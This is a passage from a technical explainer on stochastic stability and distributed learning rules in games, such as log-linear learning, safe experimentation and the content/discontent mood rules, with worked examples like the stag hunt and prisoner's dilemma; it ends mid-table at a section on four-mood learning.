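2. Find the resistance of each transition, the exponent r for which its probability divided by εʳ tends to a positive, finite number. A transition that needs no exploration has resistance 0, and one that needs two agents to explore in the same round has resistance 2. Add the resistances along each path, and keep the lowest total for each ordered pair of classes.
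3. For each class, list its rooted trees. A tree gives every other class exactly one outgoing arrow, chosen so that following the arrows always leads to the root.
4. Add up the resistances in each tree. The lowest total is the stochastic potential of the class at the root.

In a 1993 paper, H. Peyton Young proved that the stochastically stable states are exactly those in the classes with the lowest stochastic potential.

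Suppose a rule has three recurrence classes, P, Q and R, with one state each, and these resistances between them.

| | To P | To Q | To R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From P** | – | 3 | 5 |
| **From Q** | 3 | – | 1 |
| **From R** | 5 | 2 | – |

Each class is the root of three trees.

| Root | Trees and their resistances | Stochastic potential |
|---|---|---|
| P | Q→P and R→P: 8; R→Q→P: 5; Q→R→P: 6 | 5 |
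| Q | P→Q and R→Q: 5; P→R→Q: 7; R→P→Q: 8 | 5 |
| R | P→R and Q→R: 6; P→Q→R: 4; Q→P→R: 8 | 4 |

Only R is stochastically stable, although P is harder to leave. The easiest way out of P has resistance 3, and the easiest way out of R has resistance 2. But agents that leave R arrive at Q, where returning to R has resistance 1 and going on to P has resistance 3, so they nearly always go back to R.

Trees enter the calculation because of a standard result on Markov chains. Multiply the transition probabilities along the arrows of a tree, and add these products over all the trees with the same root. The long-run share of each state is proportional to its sum. If each transition here has a probability of exactly ε to the power of its resistance, the sums are

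- P: ε⁵ + ε⁶ + ε⁸
- Q: ε⁵ + ε⁷ + ε⁸
- R: ε⁴ + ε⁶ + ε⁸

R accounts for 83% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 98% at ε = 0.01. As ε shrinks, the lowest exponent determines the outcome more completely.

In some models, comparing how hard each equilibrium is to leave is enough to identify the stochastically stable ones. *Learning dynamics with social comparisons and limited memory* (Block, Fudenberg and Levine, 2019) studies large populations in which agents see the highest payoff anyone in their own population currently gets, and choose at random if they fall short of it. Once enough mistakes have upset an equilibrium, everybody starts searching, and the population can reach any other equilibrium without further mistakes. The stochastically stable equilibria are therefore the ones that take the most mistakes to upset.

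### Adaptive play and the stag hunt

In the climbing game, one mistake was enough to upset either equilibrium because the agents remembered only one round. In Young's model, adaptive play, each agent looks at a random sample of recent rounds and best-replies to how often its partner played each action in that sample. With a small probability, it instead picks an action at random. It usually takes several of these mistakes in the sample to change an agent's best reply.

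The stag hunt shows what this selects. Two hunters each choose between stag, which takes both of them to catch, and hare.

| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Agent 1 hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first. But if an agent expects its partner to hunt stag with probability p, it expects 9p from stag and 7 + p from hare, so stag is better only when p exceeds 7/8. Suppose the agents sample ten rounds out of a much longer memory. When both hunt hare, one of them has to hunt stag by mistake nine times before the other can draw a sample that makes stag its best reply. When both hunt stag, two mistaken hares are enough to make hare the best reply. With two classes, each tree is a single arrow, so the stochastic potential is 2 for (hare, hare) and 9 for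 (stag, stag). The agents therefore spend nearly all their time hunting hare, and each gets 7 instead of 9.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob reached a similar result in 1993 for a population of players who occasionally mutate. If 100 hunters all play one another, it takes roughly 88 simultaneous mutations to move them from hare to stag and roughly 13 to move them back.

Shamma (2010), in *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection*, sums up Young's result as favouring risk dominance over payoff dominance. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the better one against a partner who is equally likely to do either. Here hare earns 7.5 against such a partner and stag 4.5. The two criteria agree in Shamma's stag hunt, where a joint stag pays 3 each, a hare always pays 1 and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Stag is the best reply whenever the partner hunts stag with probability above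 one-third, so it is also risk-dominant and noise selects it.

Comparing the counts also relies on agents making mistakes equally often at both equilibria. If they erred much less often at (stag, stag), two mistakes there could be rarer than nine at (hare, hare), which would reverse the result. Rules with moods use this by making agents explore less when they are doing well.

### Log-linear learning

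Under log-linear learning, agents avoid costly mistakes more than cheap ones. In each round, one agent chosen at random revises its action while all the others repeat theirs. The reviser, agent i, picks action x with probability

e^(uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ)/τ) / Σᵧ e^(uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ)/τ)

where a₋ᵢ is what the others did in the last round. This has the same form as softmax exploration, but the agent uses its true payoffs against the others' present actions instead of estimates from past rounds. If an action pays d less than the best reply, the agent picks it with a probability of roughly e^(−d/τ) at low temperatures. Writing ε for e^(−1/τ), the resistance of a mistake is simply the payoff it loses.

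In a potential game, one can calculate the long-run shares exactly without drawing any trees. Shamma credits the formula to Blume, who published it in 1993:

share of profile a = e^(φ(a)/τ) / Σ e^(φ(a′)/τ), summed over all profiles a′

To see why, take two profiles a and a′ that differ only in agent i's action. The sum in agent i's choice rule is the same in both directions, so the probabilities of moving to a′ and to a are in the ratio e^(uᵢ(a′)/τ) to e^(uᵢ(a)/τ). By the definition of a potential, this ratio equals that of e^(φ(a′)/τ) to e^(φ(a)/τ). If the shares are also in that ratio, the pair moves from a to a′ as often as it moves back, so the shares do not change.

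In the climbing game, φ is the common payoff. At a temperature of 1, the weights are e¹¹ ≈ 59,874 for (a, a), 1,097 for (b, b), 403 for (b, c) and 148 for (c, c), and the other five profiles total about 3. The two agents therefore spend 97% of their time at the optimum and under 2% at (b, b). At a temperature of 5, the optimum's share falls to 41%.

Action c, which drew the Q-learners away from (a, a), now helps the pair reach it. From (b, b), agent 2 moves to c and loses 1. Agent 1 then moves to a and loses 6, which makes a the best reply for agent 2. The total resistance is 7, compared with 11 for the return. The escape from (b, b) still takes about 3,300 rounds on average at a temperature of 1, and far longer at lower temperatures.

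The stag hunt is also a potential game, with φ equal to 7 at (hare, hare), 1 at (stag, stag) and 0 at the other two profiles. At a temperature of 1, log-linear learners spend 99.6% of their time at (hare, hare). The potential measures what an agent would lose by switching alone, which is 7 for a hare hunter and 1 for a stag hunter, and does not reflect the two agents' combined payoff.

A designer who can measure the total payoff can avoid this by paying each hunter the sum of both payoffs. The potential is then 18 at (stag, stag), 14 at (hare, hare) and 8 elsewhere, and the pair spends 98% of its time hunting stag. Similarly, in traffic, if a toll makes total delay the potential, log-linear learners at low temperatures spend nearly all their time at the profile with the least total delay.

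### What log-linear learning assumes

Blume's formula relies on the strong assumptions that only one agent revises in any round, that this agent knows what each action it did not play would have earned, and that it can switch to any of its actions. In *Revisiting log-linear learning*, Marden and Shamma (2012) ask how far a designer can relax them while the profiles with the highest potential remain the only stochastically stable ones.

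Agents that all revise at once can do very badly. In the penalty game with k = −100 and a temperature of 1, a pair with one reviser per round spends almost all its time at (a, a) and (c, c). If both revise in every round, the pair spends about a quarter of its time at each of (a, a), (c, c), (a, c) and (c, a), so it receives −100 in about half the rounds. From (a, c), the agents keep swapping actions because each replies to what the other has just done. The share of time spent at a profile then depends on how much each action could earn with a suitable partner, not on whether the two actions fit together. Without messages, agents cannot take strict turns, but each can revise with a small probability and otherwise repeat its action. This strong form of inertia makes simultaneous revisions rare.

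A different failure occurs when some agents can change their action only a little at a time, like a robot that moves one cell per round. Shamma gives a team game in which agent 1 picks the row and agent 2 can move only one column per round.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **D** | 10 | −10 | −10 |

Without the limit, agent 2 could move straight from R to L at a loss of 9, and agent 1 would follow by moving to D. With the limit, agent 2 must first move to M, which loses 9. Returning from M to R would give it a payoff of 9, so moving on to L loses another 9. Leaving (U, R) therefore has resistance 18, while leaving (D, L) has resistance 10, so the pair spends most of its time at (U, R), where the payoff is 9, instead of at (D, L), where it is 10.

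In binary log-linear learning, Shamma's remedy, the revising agent draws one permitted alternative at random and compares it only with its present action. An agent at M that draws L compares two payoffs of 0, so the move has zero resistance. Leaving (U, R) now has resistance 9, and (D, L) is stochastically stable again. The exponential formula no longer holds for this version, but only the profiles with the highest potential are stochastically stable.

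### Log-linear learning from payoffs alone

Shamma (2009) points out that rules that rely on what untried actions would have earned need explicit communication and an explicit description of the payoffs.

The payoff-based variant replaces this knowledge with experiments. Each agent keeps a baseline, consisting of an action and the payoff it expects from it. It plays the baseline action with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. After an experiment, it compares the payoff u it has just received with its baseline payoff ū, and adopts the new action with probability

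e^(u/τ) / ( e^(u/τ) + e^(ū/τ) )

At a temperature of 1, an agent with a baseline payoff of 7 has about an 88% chance of adopting an action that has just yielded 9, and about a 27% chance of adopting one that yielded 6. Marden and Shamma proved that only the profiles with the highest potential are stochastically stable under this rule.

An agent that compares its experiment with its baseline assumes that no other agent has changed its action in between. Experiments must therefore be rare enough that two agents rarely experiment at the same time. As the designer lowers the temperature, the exploration rate must also fall quickly. Otherwise, joint experiments become more common than the moves in which a single agent accepts a lower payoff, and the result depends on those moves.

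For games with random payoffs, *Equilibrium selection in potential games with noisy rewards* gives a version of the rule under which the profiles with the highest potential are still the only stochastically stable ones. Like the original rule, all these variants are designed to select the profiles with the highest potential, so they still select hare in the stag hunt.

### Safe experimentation in team games

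If two hare hunters both happen to try stag in the same round, both see their payoff rise from 7 to 9. Marden and colleagues designed a rule for team games, safe experimentation dynamics, that relies on such lucky joint experiments:

1. In the first round, each agent plays a random action. This becomes its baseline action, and the payoff becomes its record.
2. In every later round, it plays its baseline action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks any of its actions at random.
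3. If the payoff beats its record, the action it has just played becomes its baseline and the payoff its new record. Otherwise it changes nothing.

The rule is "safe" because the payoff at the agents' baseline actions never falls. It resembles distributed Q-learning but needs less memory, because each agent stores one record instead of a best payoff for each action.

The proof needs no trees. If agent i has mᵢ actions, then in any round, whatever the baselines are, the n agents together play a best profile with a probability of at least

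(ε/m₁) · (ε/m₂) · … · (ε/mₙ)

The agents will therefore sooner or later play a profile that gives the highest possible payoff. Since they all receive the same payoff, they all exceed their previous best in the same round, and each adopts its own action in that profile as its baseline. No later payoff can be higher, so no agent changes its baseline again. From then on, each agent plays its baseline action with a probability of at least 1 − ε, and all n agents do so together with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The designer can bring this probability as close to 1 as desired by choosing a small enough ε.

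A small ε also delays the discovery of a better joint action. In the climbing game with ε = 0.1, agents with baselines at (b, b) take 900 rounds on average to find (a, a) and then play it 87% of the time. With ε = 0.01, they take 90,000 rounds on average and then play it 98.7% of the time.

If exploration fades slowly enough, agents get both early searching and late stability. For n agents, Marden and colleagues suggest an exploration rate of (1/t)^(1/n) in round t. The chance of a successful joint experiment then falls in proportion to 1/t, and because the sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite, the agents find the optimum with probability 1. If two agents each explored at a rate of 1/t, the chance would fall like 1/t², whose sum is finite, and they might never find it. *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret, 2025) also lets exploration fade slowly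 in a rule with moods, and compares this to simulated annealing, an optimisation method that gradually lowers a temperature. Its agents also stop exploring once they receive the highest payoff the game can give. A designer who knows that the highest payoff in the climbing game is 11 could use the same shortcut.

Safe experimentation needs common payoffs because all agents must break their records together. In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, each player eventually sets its record by playing B while the other plays A, so both end up playing B permanently, as distributed Q-learners do. The stag hunt's payoffs are not common either, but both hunters get their highest payoff, 9, only when they hunt stag together. They therefore end up hunting stag, unlike log-linear learners.

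Like distributed Q-learning, the rule fails when payoffs are random, even in team games. In the partly random climbing game, a single payoff of 14 would permanently fix both baselines at (b, b).

### Experimenting when payoffs differ

For weakly acyclic games, Marden and colleagues replace the record with a baseline payoff that can fall as well as rise. Under simple experimentation dynamics, an agent that has experimented adopts the new action if its payoff exceeded the baseline, and otherwise keeps its baseline. An agent that has not experimented keeps its action and takes its latest payoff as the new baseline.

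Resistance explains why this works. Away from an equilibrium, some agent can gain by switching alone. One experiment is therefore enough to move the agents a step along a path towards an equilibrium, and each step has resistance 1. At an equilibrium, an agent never gains by experimenting alone, so leaving takes at least two experiments, either in the same round or in successive ones. Trees rooted at equilibria therefore have the lowest resistance. By choosing a small enough ε, the designer can make the long-run probability that the agents play an equilibrium in any given round as close to 1 as they like.

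The theorem does not guarantee the best equilibrium, and in the climbing game the agents also spend a lasting share of their time at the worse one. Moving from (b, b) to (a, a) takes two simultaneous experiments, but two successive ones are enough to upset (a, a). Suppose agent 1 tries b at (a, a) and both receive −30. Agent 1 returns to a, but agent 2 did not experiment, so its baseline payoff is now −30. If agent 2 tries c in the next round, it gets 0, a large improvement on its baseline, and adopts c. If it had waited a round before lowering its baseline, it would have seen its payoff return to 11. Some rules with moods add such a delay.

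Marden and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers who could each take one of four routes through a network and explored at a rate of 0.25%. Over 10,000 rounds, traffic approached the only equilibrium, in which all drivers take the same route and their delays add up to 2,000. With tolls, total delay fell to about 1,500, the lowest possible. At least one driver was off their baseline route in about 85% of rounds, so the drivers were usually near the equilibrium but seldom exactly at it.

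When payoffs are noisy, agents in the method of Marden and colleagues keep their baselines fixed for a long phase, experiment occasionally, and average the payoffs from each action. At the end of the phase, each agent lists the actions that beat its baseline by more than a set tolerance. If there are any, it keeps its baseline with a fixed probability, its inertia, and otherwise switches to one of them at random. With long enough phases, the agents nearly always identify the better replies correctly, so they behave like the best-reply process with inertia, except that they may switch to any better reply. The guarantee again covers all weakly acyclic games. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part B* (Chasparis, 2025) analyses stochastic stability in the same class of games for a different payoff-based rule, also with noise.

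Averaging out noise takes many rounds. In the simulation of the 1,000 drivers with noisy delays, each phase lasted 500,000 rounds, so the 60 phases that Marden and colleagues plot took 30 million.

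## Two moods: reaching the highest total payoff

In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, log-linear learners, safe experimenters and distributed Q-learners all end at (B, B), the profile with the lowest welfare. Agents following these rules judge an action only by their own payoff, and B always earns them more. In the working-paper version of *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, Marden, Young and Pao (2011) give a rule that can avoid this outcome even though agents cannot see each other's payoffs. Under their rule, an agent whose payoff changes usually starts acting at random. This changes the payoffs of other agents, which then start searching too, and the search is most likely to end at the profile with the highest welfare.

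### The rule

The designer first rescales all payoffs so that they are at least 0 and below 1. Each agent has a baseline action, a baseline payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent. The agents share an exploration rate ε and an exponent c, which must be at least the number of agents, n. In every round:

1. A content agent plays its baseline action with probability 1 − εᶜ. Otherwise it experiments with one of its other actions, picked at random.
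2. A discontent agent picks one of all its actions at random.
3. If a content agent has played its baseline action and received exactly its baseline payoff, it changes nothing.
4. In every other case, the agent takes the action it has just played and the payoff u it has just received as its new baseline. It becomes content with this baseline with probability ε^(1−u), and otherwise discontent.

In step 4, the agent decides whether to accept its new payoff without comparing it with the old one. With ε = 0.01, it accepts a payoff of 0.9 with probability 63%, 0.5 with probability 10% and 0.1 with probability below 2%. Unlike agents under simple experimentation dynamics, it never goes back to its old baseline after a disappointing experiment.

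### One cycle, from a poor profile to the best one

The version that Marden, Young and Pao published in 2014 illustrates the rule with this prisoner's dilemma.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 4/5 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 4/5, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

One figure in the paper shows 5/4 where the calculations use 4/5. The 5/4 must be a misprint, since payoffs have to stay below 1.

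Suppose that ε = 0.01 and c = 2, and that both agents are content at (B, B), each with a baseline payoff of 1/3. Each experiments with probability 0.0001 per round, so on average about 5,000 rounds pass before either does. Because experiments are so rare, each agent's payoff is steady, and any change is a sign that another agent has moved. If content agents experimented often, their partners' payoffs would keep changing and no agent would stay content for long.

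Then agent 1 tries A and receives 0. It accepts this with probability 1%, so it almost certainly becomes discontent. Agent 2 has played B as usual, but its payoff has jumped from 1/3 to 4/5. Because its payoff has changed, even though for the better, agent 2 accepts the new payoff with probability 40% and otherwise becomes discontent. If it accepts, it usually becomes discontent soon afterwards, when agent 1 happens to play B and agent 2's payoff falls back to 1/3.

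Both agents now search at random, so each of the four profiles comes up in a quarter of the rounds. That includes (A, A), which neither agent could have reached by switching alone. How long they stay at a profile depends on whether they accept its payoffs.

| Profile | Agent 1 accepts | Agent 2 accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 32% | 32% | 10% |
| (A, B) | 1% | 40% | 0.4% |
| (B, A) | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
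| (B, B) | 5% | 5% | 0.2% |

The agents may also accept one after the other. If agent 1 becomes content at (A, A) first, it stays content while agent 2 happens to play A, which gives agent 2 a few more chances to accept. The search takes about 30 rounds on average and usually ends at (A, A), where the pair stays for about 5,000 rounds. If the agents accepted every payoff with the same probability, the search would be equally likely to end at any of the four profiles.

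### Why the highest welfare wins

Marden, Young and Pao's theorem applies to every interdependent game in which all agents follow the rule. The stochastically stable states are exactly those in which all agents are content, their baseline actions together maximise total payoff, and their baseline payoffs are the ones those actions produce. The proof uses resistance trees and has four steps.

When ε is zero, content agents never experiment. Discontent agents never become content, because their probability of doing so, ε^(1−u), is zero for every payoff u below 1. If all agents are discontent, they play random profiles forever, and these states form one recurrence class. If all agents are content and their baseline payoffs match their baseline actions, the state never changes, so each action profile has its own recurrence class.

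No other state recurs. If some agents are content and others discontent, interdependence means that the discontent ones can change the payoff of some content agent. They play at random, so they eventually do, and that agent becomes discontent too. This continues until all agents are discontent. Without interdependence, some agents could stay content forever while others never settle. If all agents are content but one has a baseline payoff that doesn't match the baseline actions, it receives a different payoff in the next round and becomes discontent, and the discontent then spreads to all agents in the same way.

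Once all agents are content and have matching baselines, nothing changes until one of them experiments, which has resistance c. A single experiment is enough to make everyone discontent, because the experimenter can become discontent with no further resistance and the others follow as in the first step. Leaving any profile therefore has resistance c, whether its total payoff is high or low.

**The cost of entering a profile.** For all agents to become content at a profile, each must accept its payoff uᵢ, which has resistance 1 − uᵢ. The total is

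(1 − u₁) + (1 − u₂) + … + (1 − uₙ) = n − W

where W is the welfare of the profile. One round is enough, since discontent agents play any given profile with a probability that does not depend on ε. No agent knows W or needs to. Each decides on its own payoff alone, but the probability that all of them accept is the product of their separate probabilities, so the exponents add up to n − W.

**The trees.** Let K be the number of action profiles. The cheapest tree rooted at a profile has an arrow from each of the other K − 1 profiles to the all-discontent class, at a cost of c each, and one arrow from there to the root. Its resistance is

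c(K − 1) + n − W

Shah and Marden argue that no other tree with this root can have a lower total resistance. Every such tree must have an arrow out of each of the other K − 1 profiles, and each of these arrows requires an experiment. On the path from the all-discontent class to the root, every agent must at some point accept its payoff at the root.

The first term is the same for all profiles, so the profile with the highest welfare has the lowest stochastic potential. A tree rooted at the all-discontent class needs K arrows, each with resistance c, for a total of cK. This exceeds the potential of the best profile by c − (n − W). If c is at least n, the difference is positive unless every payoff in the game is zero.

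None of this requires the agents to be at an equilibrium. The guarantee concerns the share of time they spend at the best profile as ε goes to zero, so with a fixed ε they still leave it from time to time. Menon and Baras (2013), in *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality*, showed that if ε shrinks at a suitable rate, the probability that the agents are at a welfare-maximising profile tends to 1, a stronger guarantee that Marden, Young and Pao's rule lacked.

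### Checking the prisoner's dilemma

With two agents and c = 2, the formulas give these resistances between the classes of the prisoner's dilemma above.

| | To (A, A) | To (A, B) | To (B, A) | To (B, B) | To all discontent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From (A, A)** | – | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.33 | 2 |
| **From (A, B)** | 2.5 | – | 3.2 | 3.33 | 2 |
| **From (B, A)** | 2.5 | 3.2 | – | 3.33 | 2 |
| **From (B, B)** | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | – | 2 |
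| **From all discontent** | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.33 | – |

For example, the move from (A, A) to (B, A) has a resistance of 2 for agent 1's experiment, plus 0.2 for agent 1 to accept a payoff of 4/5 and 1 for agent 2 to accept a payoff of 0. The minimum-resistance tree for each class goes through the all-discontent class.

| Root | Cheapest tree | Stochastic potential |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 2 + 2 + 2 + 0.5 | 6.5 |
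| (A, B) or (B, A) | 2 + 2 + 2 + 1.2 | 7.2 |
| (B, B) | 2 + 2 + 2 + 1.33 | 7.33 |
| All discontent | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 | 8 |

Only (A, A) is stochastically stable. The gaps between the potentials also roughly measure how firmly the agents settle there. The pair spends about ε^0.7 times as long at (A, B) as at (A, A), because the potentials differ by 7.2 − 6.5 = 0.7. The pair is at (A, A) about 90% of the time when ε = 0.01 and about 98% when ε = 0.001.

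The 2011 working paper uses a dilemma with smaller differences in welfare, where the payoffs are 1/2, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 instead of 3/4, 4/5, 1/3 and 0. The potentials are then 7 for (A, A), 7.33 for each of the other three profiles, and 8 for the state in which every agent is discontent. By the same estimate, agents play the best profile only about 60% of the time at ε = 0.01. When profiles have similar welfare, agents therefore need a smaller ε to play the best one as often.

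### Why agents stay where each could gain by leaving

At (A, A), either agent could earn 4/5 instead of 3/4 by switching to B alone. Suppose agent 1 does so, again with ε = 0.01. Agent 1 accepts the higher payoff 40% of the time. But agent 2's payoff has fallen from 3/4 to 0, so agent 2 almost certainly becomes discontent and picks its next action at random. As soon as agent 2 picks B, agent 1's payoff falls to 1/3, and agent 1 is 95% likely to become discontent too.

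Agent 1's gain of 0.05 therefore lasts for a round or two. The pair then searches for about 30 rounds, averaging about 0.47 each, so agent 1 loses far more than it gained. The effect resembles a punishment, but agent 2 does not know that agent 1 moved and reacts the same way to any change in its own payoff.

Agents stay at (A, A), even though one of them could earn more by switching to B, because a content agent experiments at the same tiny rate whether or not another action would pay more. Under the rules that lead to equilibria, an agent that experiments at (A, A) earns more and keeps the new action, while one that experiments at (B, B) earns less and returns to B, so equilibria are harder to leave. Under the two-mood rule, any experiment can send everyone searching, so equilibria lose this advantage and profiles differ only in how hard they are to enter. Reaching the highest total payoff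 depends on all agents following the rule, since Shah and Marden prove that a single agent using a different one can steer the others to the profile it prefers.

### Repairing and adapting the rule

A content agent usually becomes discontent after its payoff rises, which seems wasteful. Taupin and colleagues list this among the rule's unintuitive behaviours and propose a version without it. In their version, a content agent that has kept to its baseline action adopts a higher payoff as its new baseline and becomes discontent only if its payoff falls. After an experiment that does not raise its payoff, it returns to its old baseline.

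A single experiment can still start a search. If agent 1 tries A at (B, B) and returns to B, agent 2 receives 4/5 for one round and adopts that payoff as its baseline. When agent 2 gets 1/3 again in the next round, it becomes discontent. Taupin and colleagues prove that the welfare guarantee still holds in interdependent games if agents accept payoffs with suitable probabilities. If the game has a profile that gives every agent the highest possible payoff, the agents reach such a profile with probability 1 and stay there.

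*Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (2015) applies the same moods and acceptance probabilities to whole strategies instead of single actions. Each agent tries a strategy for a period and becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), where u is now its average payoff over that period.

Designers who can afford one bit of communication can drop the moods altogether. In the method of Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback*, all agents play random actions during a fixed exploration phase. After each round, every agent broadcasts a 1 with probability ε^(1−u) and a 0 otherwise. All agents send a 1 after a given profile with probability

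ε^(n − W)

which is the same quantity that governs entry in the two-mood rule. Each agent counts how often each of its own actions was part of a round in which everyone sent a 1, and afterwards always plays the action with the highest count.

The game does not have to be interdependent, because the bits give agents the information they would otherwise have to get from payoffs. The guarantee requires a unique best profile and an ε below a limit that depends on the gap between the best and second-best profiles. The expected welfare loss, compared with always playing the best profile, then grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Without the bits, learning can be very slow. In a ten-agent game that Kiremitci and colleagues simulated, agents using the original two-mood rule played the best profile in a negligible share of 10¹⁰ rounds.

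### Random disturbances

Marden, Young and Pao suggest their rule for wind farms but assume that the wind stays the same. In a real farm, a turbine's power would differ from its baseline in nearly every round, so the turbines would keep becoming discontent and never settle.

Ramesh, Schmitt and Lygeros (2018), in *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances*, add a tolerance. A content agent that has played its baseline action now changes nothing if its payoff is within ρ of its baseline payoff. The rest of the rule stays the same. Their theorem makes several assumptions:

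- In each round, chance draws a disturbance from the same finite list, independently of earlier rounds.
- The designer knows ρ, the most that the disturbance can change any agent's payoff at any fixed profile.
- The game satisfies a stronger form of interdependence, in which every proper subset of agents can change the payoff of some agent outside it by more than ρ.

The third assumption fails when the noise is large compared with the effects that agents have on one another. In the partly random climbing game, (b, b) pays 14 or 0, so ρ is 14 before rescaling. At (c, c), where both agents receive 5, neither can change the other's payoff by more than 5, so a discontent agent could never make its partner discontent.

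Tolerance also creates states that the original rule does not have. Some agents may switch to new actions without the others noticing, so different agents' baselines belong to different profiles. Ramesh and colleagues prove that these states are not stochastically stable.

A more serious limitation of their theorem is that the rule selects the profile with the highest welfare under the most favourable disturbance, which need not be the best one on average. Agents can become content after a single round, and are more likely to do so if that round is lucky. Once content, they tolerate unlucky rounds.

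Suppose two robots earn 0.75 each whenever they meet at bay A. At bay B they earn 0.6 each or 0.8 each with equal chance, and they earn nothing if they go to different bays. The tolerance ρ is 0.2, and the stronger form of interdependence holds. The highest possible welfare is 1.5 at bay A and 1.6 at bay B, so for very small ε the robots spend nearly all their time at B, where their welfare averages only 1.4. Distributed Q-learners make the same mistake when they treat lucky payoffs as reliable.

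Ramesh and colleagues' first simulation cannot show this problem, because the best profile in their two-agent game has a total payoff of 1.7 under both disturbances. In one typical run of a million rounds, the agents spent 95% of their time in one of the states the theorem predicts. But ε started at 0.1 and shrank by 0.005% every round, so content agents would experiment only about 200 times in the whole run, nearly always in the first 50,000 rounds. The 95% therefore mostly reflects where the agents were when exploration died out.

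The second simulation covers ten on-ramps of a motorway in Grenoble, with real traffic demand from five weekdays as the disturbance. Each ramp either controls only the traffic next to it or coordinates with the next ramp downstream. After 1,000 rounds, the ramps had settled on a pattern that cut travel time by 31% compared with no coordination.

The theorem does not cover this run. Ramesh and colleagues chose ρ = 0.6 for speed instead of calculating it, and the ramps broadcast their moods to one another to make up for any missing interdependence. With ε = 0.0001 and c = 10, the probability that a content ramp experiments is 10⁻⁴⁰, so in practice it never does. The ramps therefore tried only 36 of the 1,024 possible patterns and stopped at the first one that all of them accepted. Its total payoff was high, at 9.6 out of 10, because the ramps are much less likely to accept lower totals. The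 probability that all ten accept in the same round is about 2.5% for a total of 9.6 and 0.01% for a total of 9.

When payoffs are random, agents can aim for the highest average payoff by first measuring their own averages. In the rule that Taupin and colleagues propose, each agent holds its action for a whole period and averages its payoffs. It then sorts the average into one of a fixed number of equal bins, and reacts only if the new bin is at least two away from its baseline bin. Payoffs may follow any distribution between 0 and 1, and the periods need to grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The agents cannot distinguish profiles whose average welfare is too close, and finer bins require longer periods. The rule has four moods instead of two, and it selects equilibria even when other profiles have higher welfare.

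Bistritz and Leshem (2018), in *Game of Thrones*, keep two moods and aim directly for the highest average welfare, but only in one kind of game. Several radio users each choose a channel, and the quality of a channel differs from user to user and varies at random. If two users pick the same channel, both get nothing. This game is not interdependent, because the other users cannot do anything for two who have collided. The users repeat three phases:

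1. They explore the channels and estimate how good each one is for them on average, ignoring collisions, which they recognise by a payoff of exactly zero.
2. They play the two-mood rule with these estimates as fixed payoffs. A content user that keeps its channel stays content unless it receives zero.
3. Each user plays the channel that it played most often in recent rounds of phase 2.

If ε is small enough, the users spend more than half of phase 2 at the best assignment, so each can identify its own part in it by counting. The third phase doubles in length every time while the first two grow slowly, so the users spend a shrinking share of their time exploring. The total payoff they lose compared with the best assignment grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. The method needs no messages, but the users must start their phases together, and the alarm works only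 because users can always tell when they have collided.

### Agents that compare their payoffs with others'

An agent's mood can also depend on how its payoff compares with those of its peers. Block and colleagues study two large populations in which each agent plays against everyone in the other population and is content only if its payoff is close to the highest in its own population. Agents see that highest payoff but not the action that produced it, so discontent agents have to search at random.

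The highest payoff is a useful benchmark because the model includes a few committed agents who always play the same action, with at least one for every action. Someone is therefore always playing the best reply, and a content agent knows that its own action is nearly as good, even though it may not know which action is the best reply. Agents under the two-mood rule cannot find out whether their own action is nearly as good as the best reply. The model also has inertia, because each agent reconsiders its mood only with some probability in each round, and exploration, because rare mistakes make agents discontent.

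Without mistakes, the population always ends up at an approximate equilibrium. With rare mistakes, it spends nearly all its time at the equilibria that take the most mistakes to upset, regardless of their payoffs. In the stag hunt, that means hunting hare for a payoff of 7 each instead of stag for 9, as under adaptive play. If everyone hunts hare, nobody sees a hunter who does better, so nobody becomes discontent.

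Two agents who follow the two-mood rule would mostly hunt stag. With payoffs divided by 10, welfare is 1.8 when both hunt stag and 1.4 when both hunt hare, and discontent agents accept higher payoffs more easily. Block and colleagues' discontent agents instead settle on whatever is a best reply at the time, regardless of the size of its payoff.

A single mistake can upset any mixed equilibrium, but the number of mistakes needed to upset a pure equilibrium grows in proportion to population size. Large populations therefore spend less time at mixed equilibria than at any pure one, even when a mixed equilibrium gives a higher payoff.

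Block and colleagues also consider agents who see which actions earned the highest payoffs and remember them for several rounds. Discontent agents then choose only among these actions and their own last one. With a short memory, they can cycle, as under the best-reply process with inertia. With a long enough memory, play comes close to an equilibrium in nearly all games, but a mixed equilibrium may now be more likely than a pure one.

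Such comparisons make sense only between agents in the same position. Hunters in one population all face the same opponents and can choose from the same actions. But in a wind farm, a turbine in the third row will produce less than one in the first, whatever it does. If it compared its output with the best in the farm, it would stay discontent forever.

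## Four moods: reaching the best equilibrium

The two-mood rule can settle on a profile that is not an equilibrium, which is risky if the agents belong to different owners. *Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008) describes an older rule with two more moods, in which an agent waits to see whether a change in its payoff lasts. This makes equilibria harder to leave. *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2010) refines the rule so that agents favour the equilibrium with the highest welfare.

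### The moves

Each agent again has a baseline action, a baseline payoff and a mood, which is now content, hopeful, watchful or discontent. A content agent experiments with probability ε per round. The table shows how an agent reacts to its payoff.

| Mood | Action | Payoff below baseline | Payoff equal to baseline | Payoff above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
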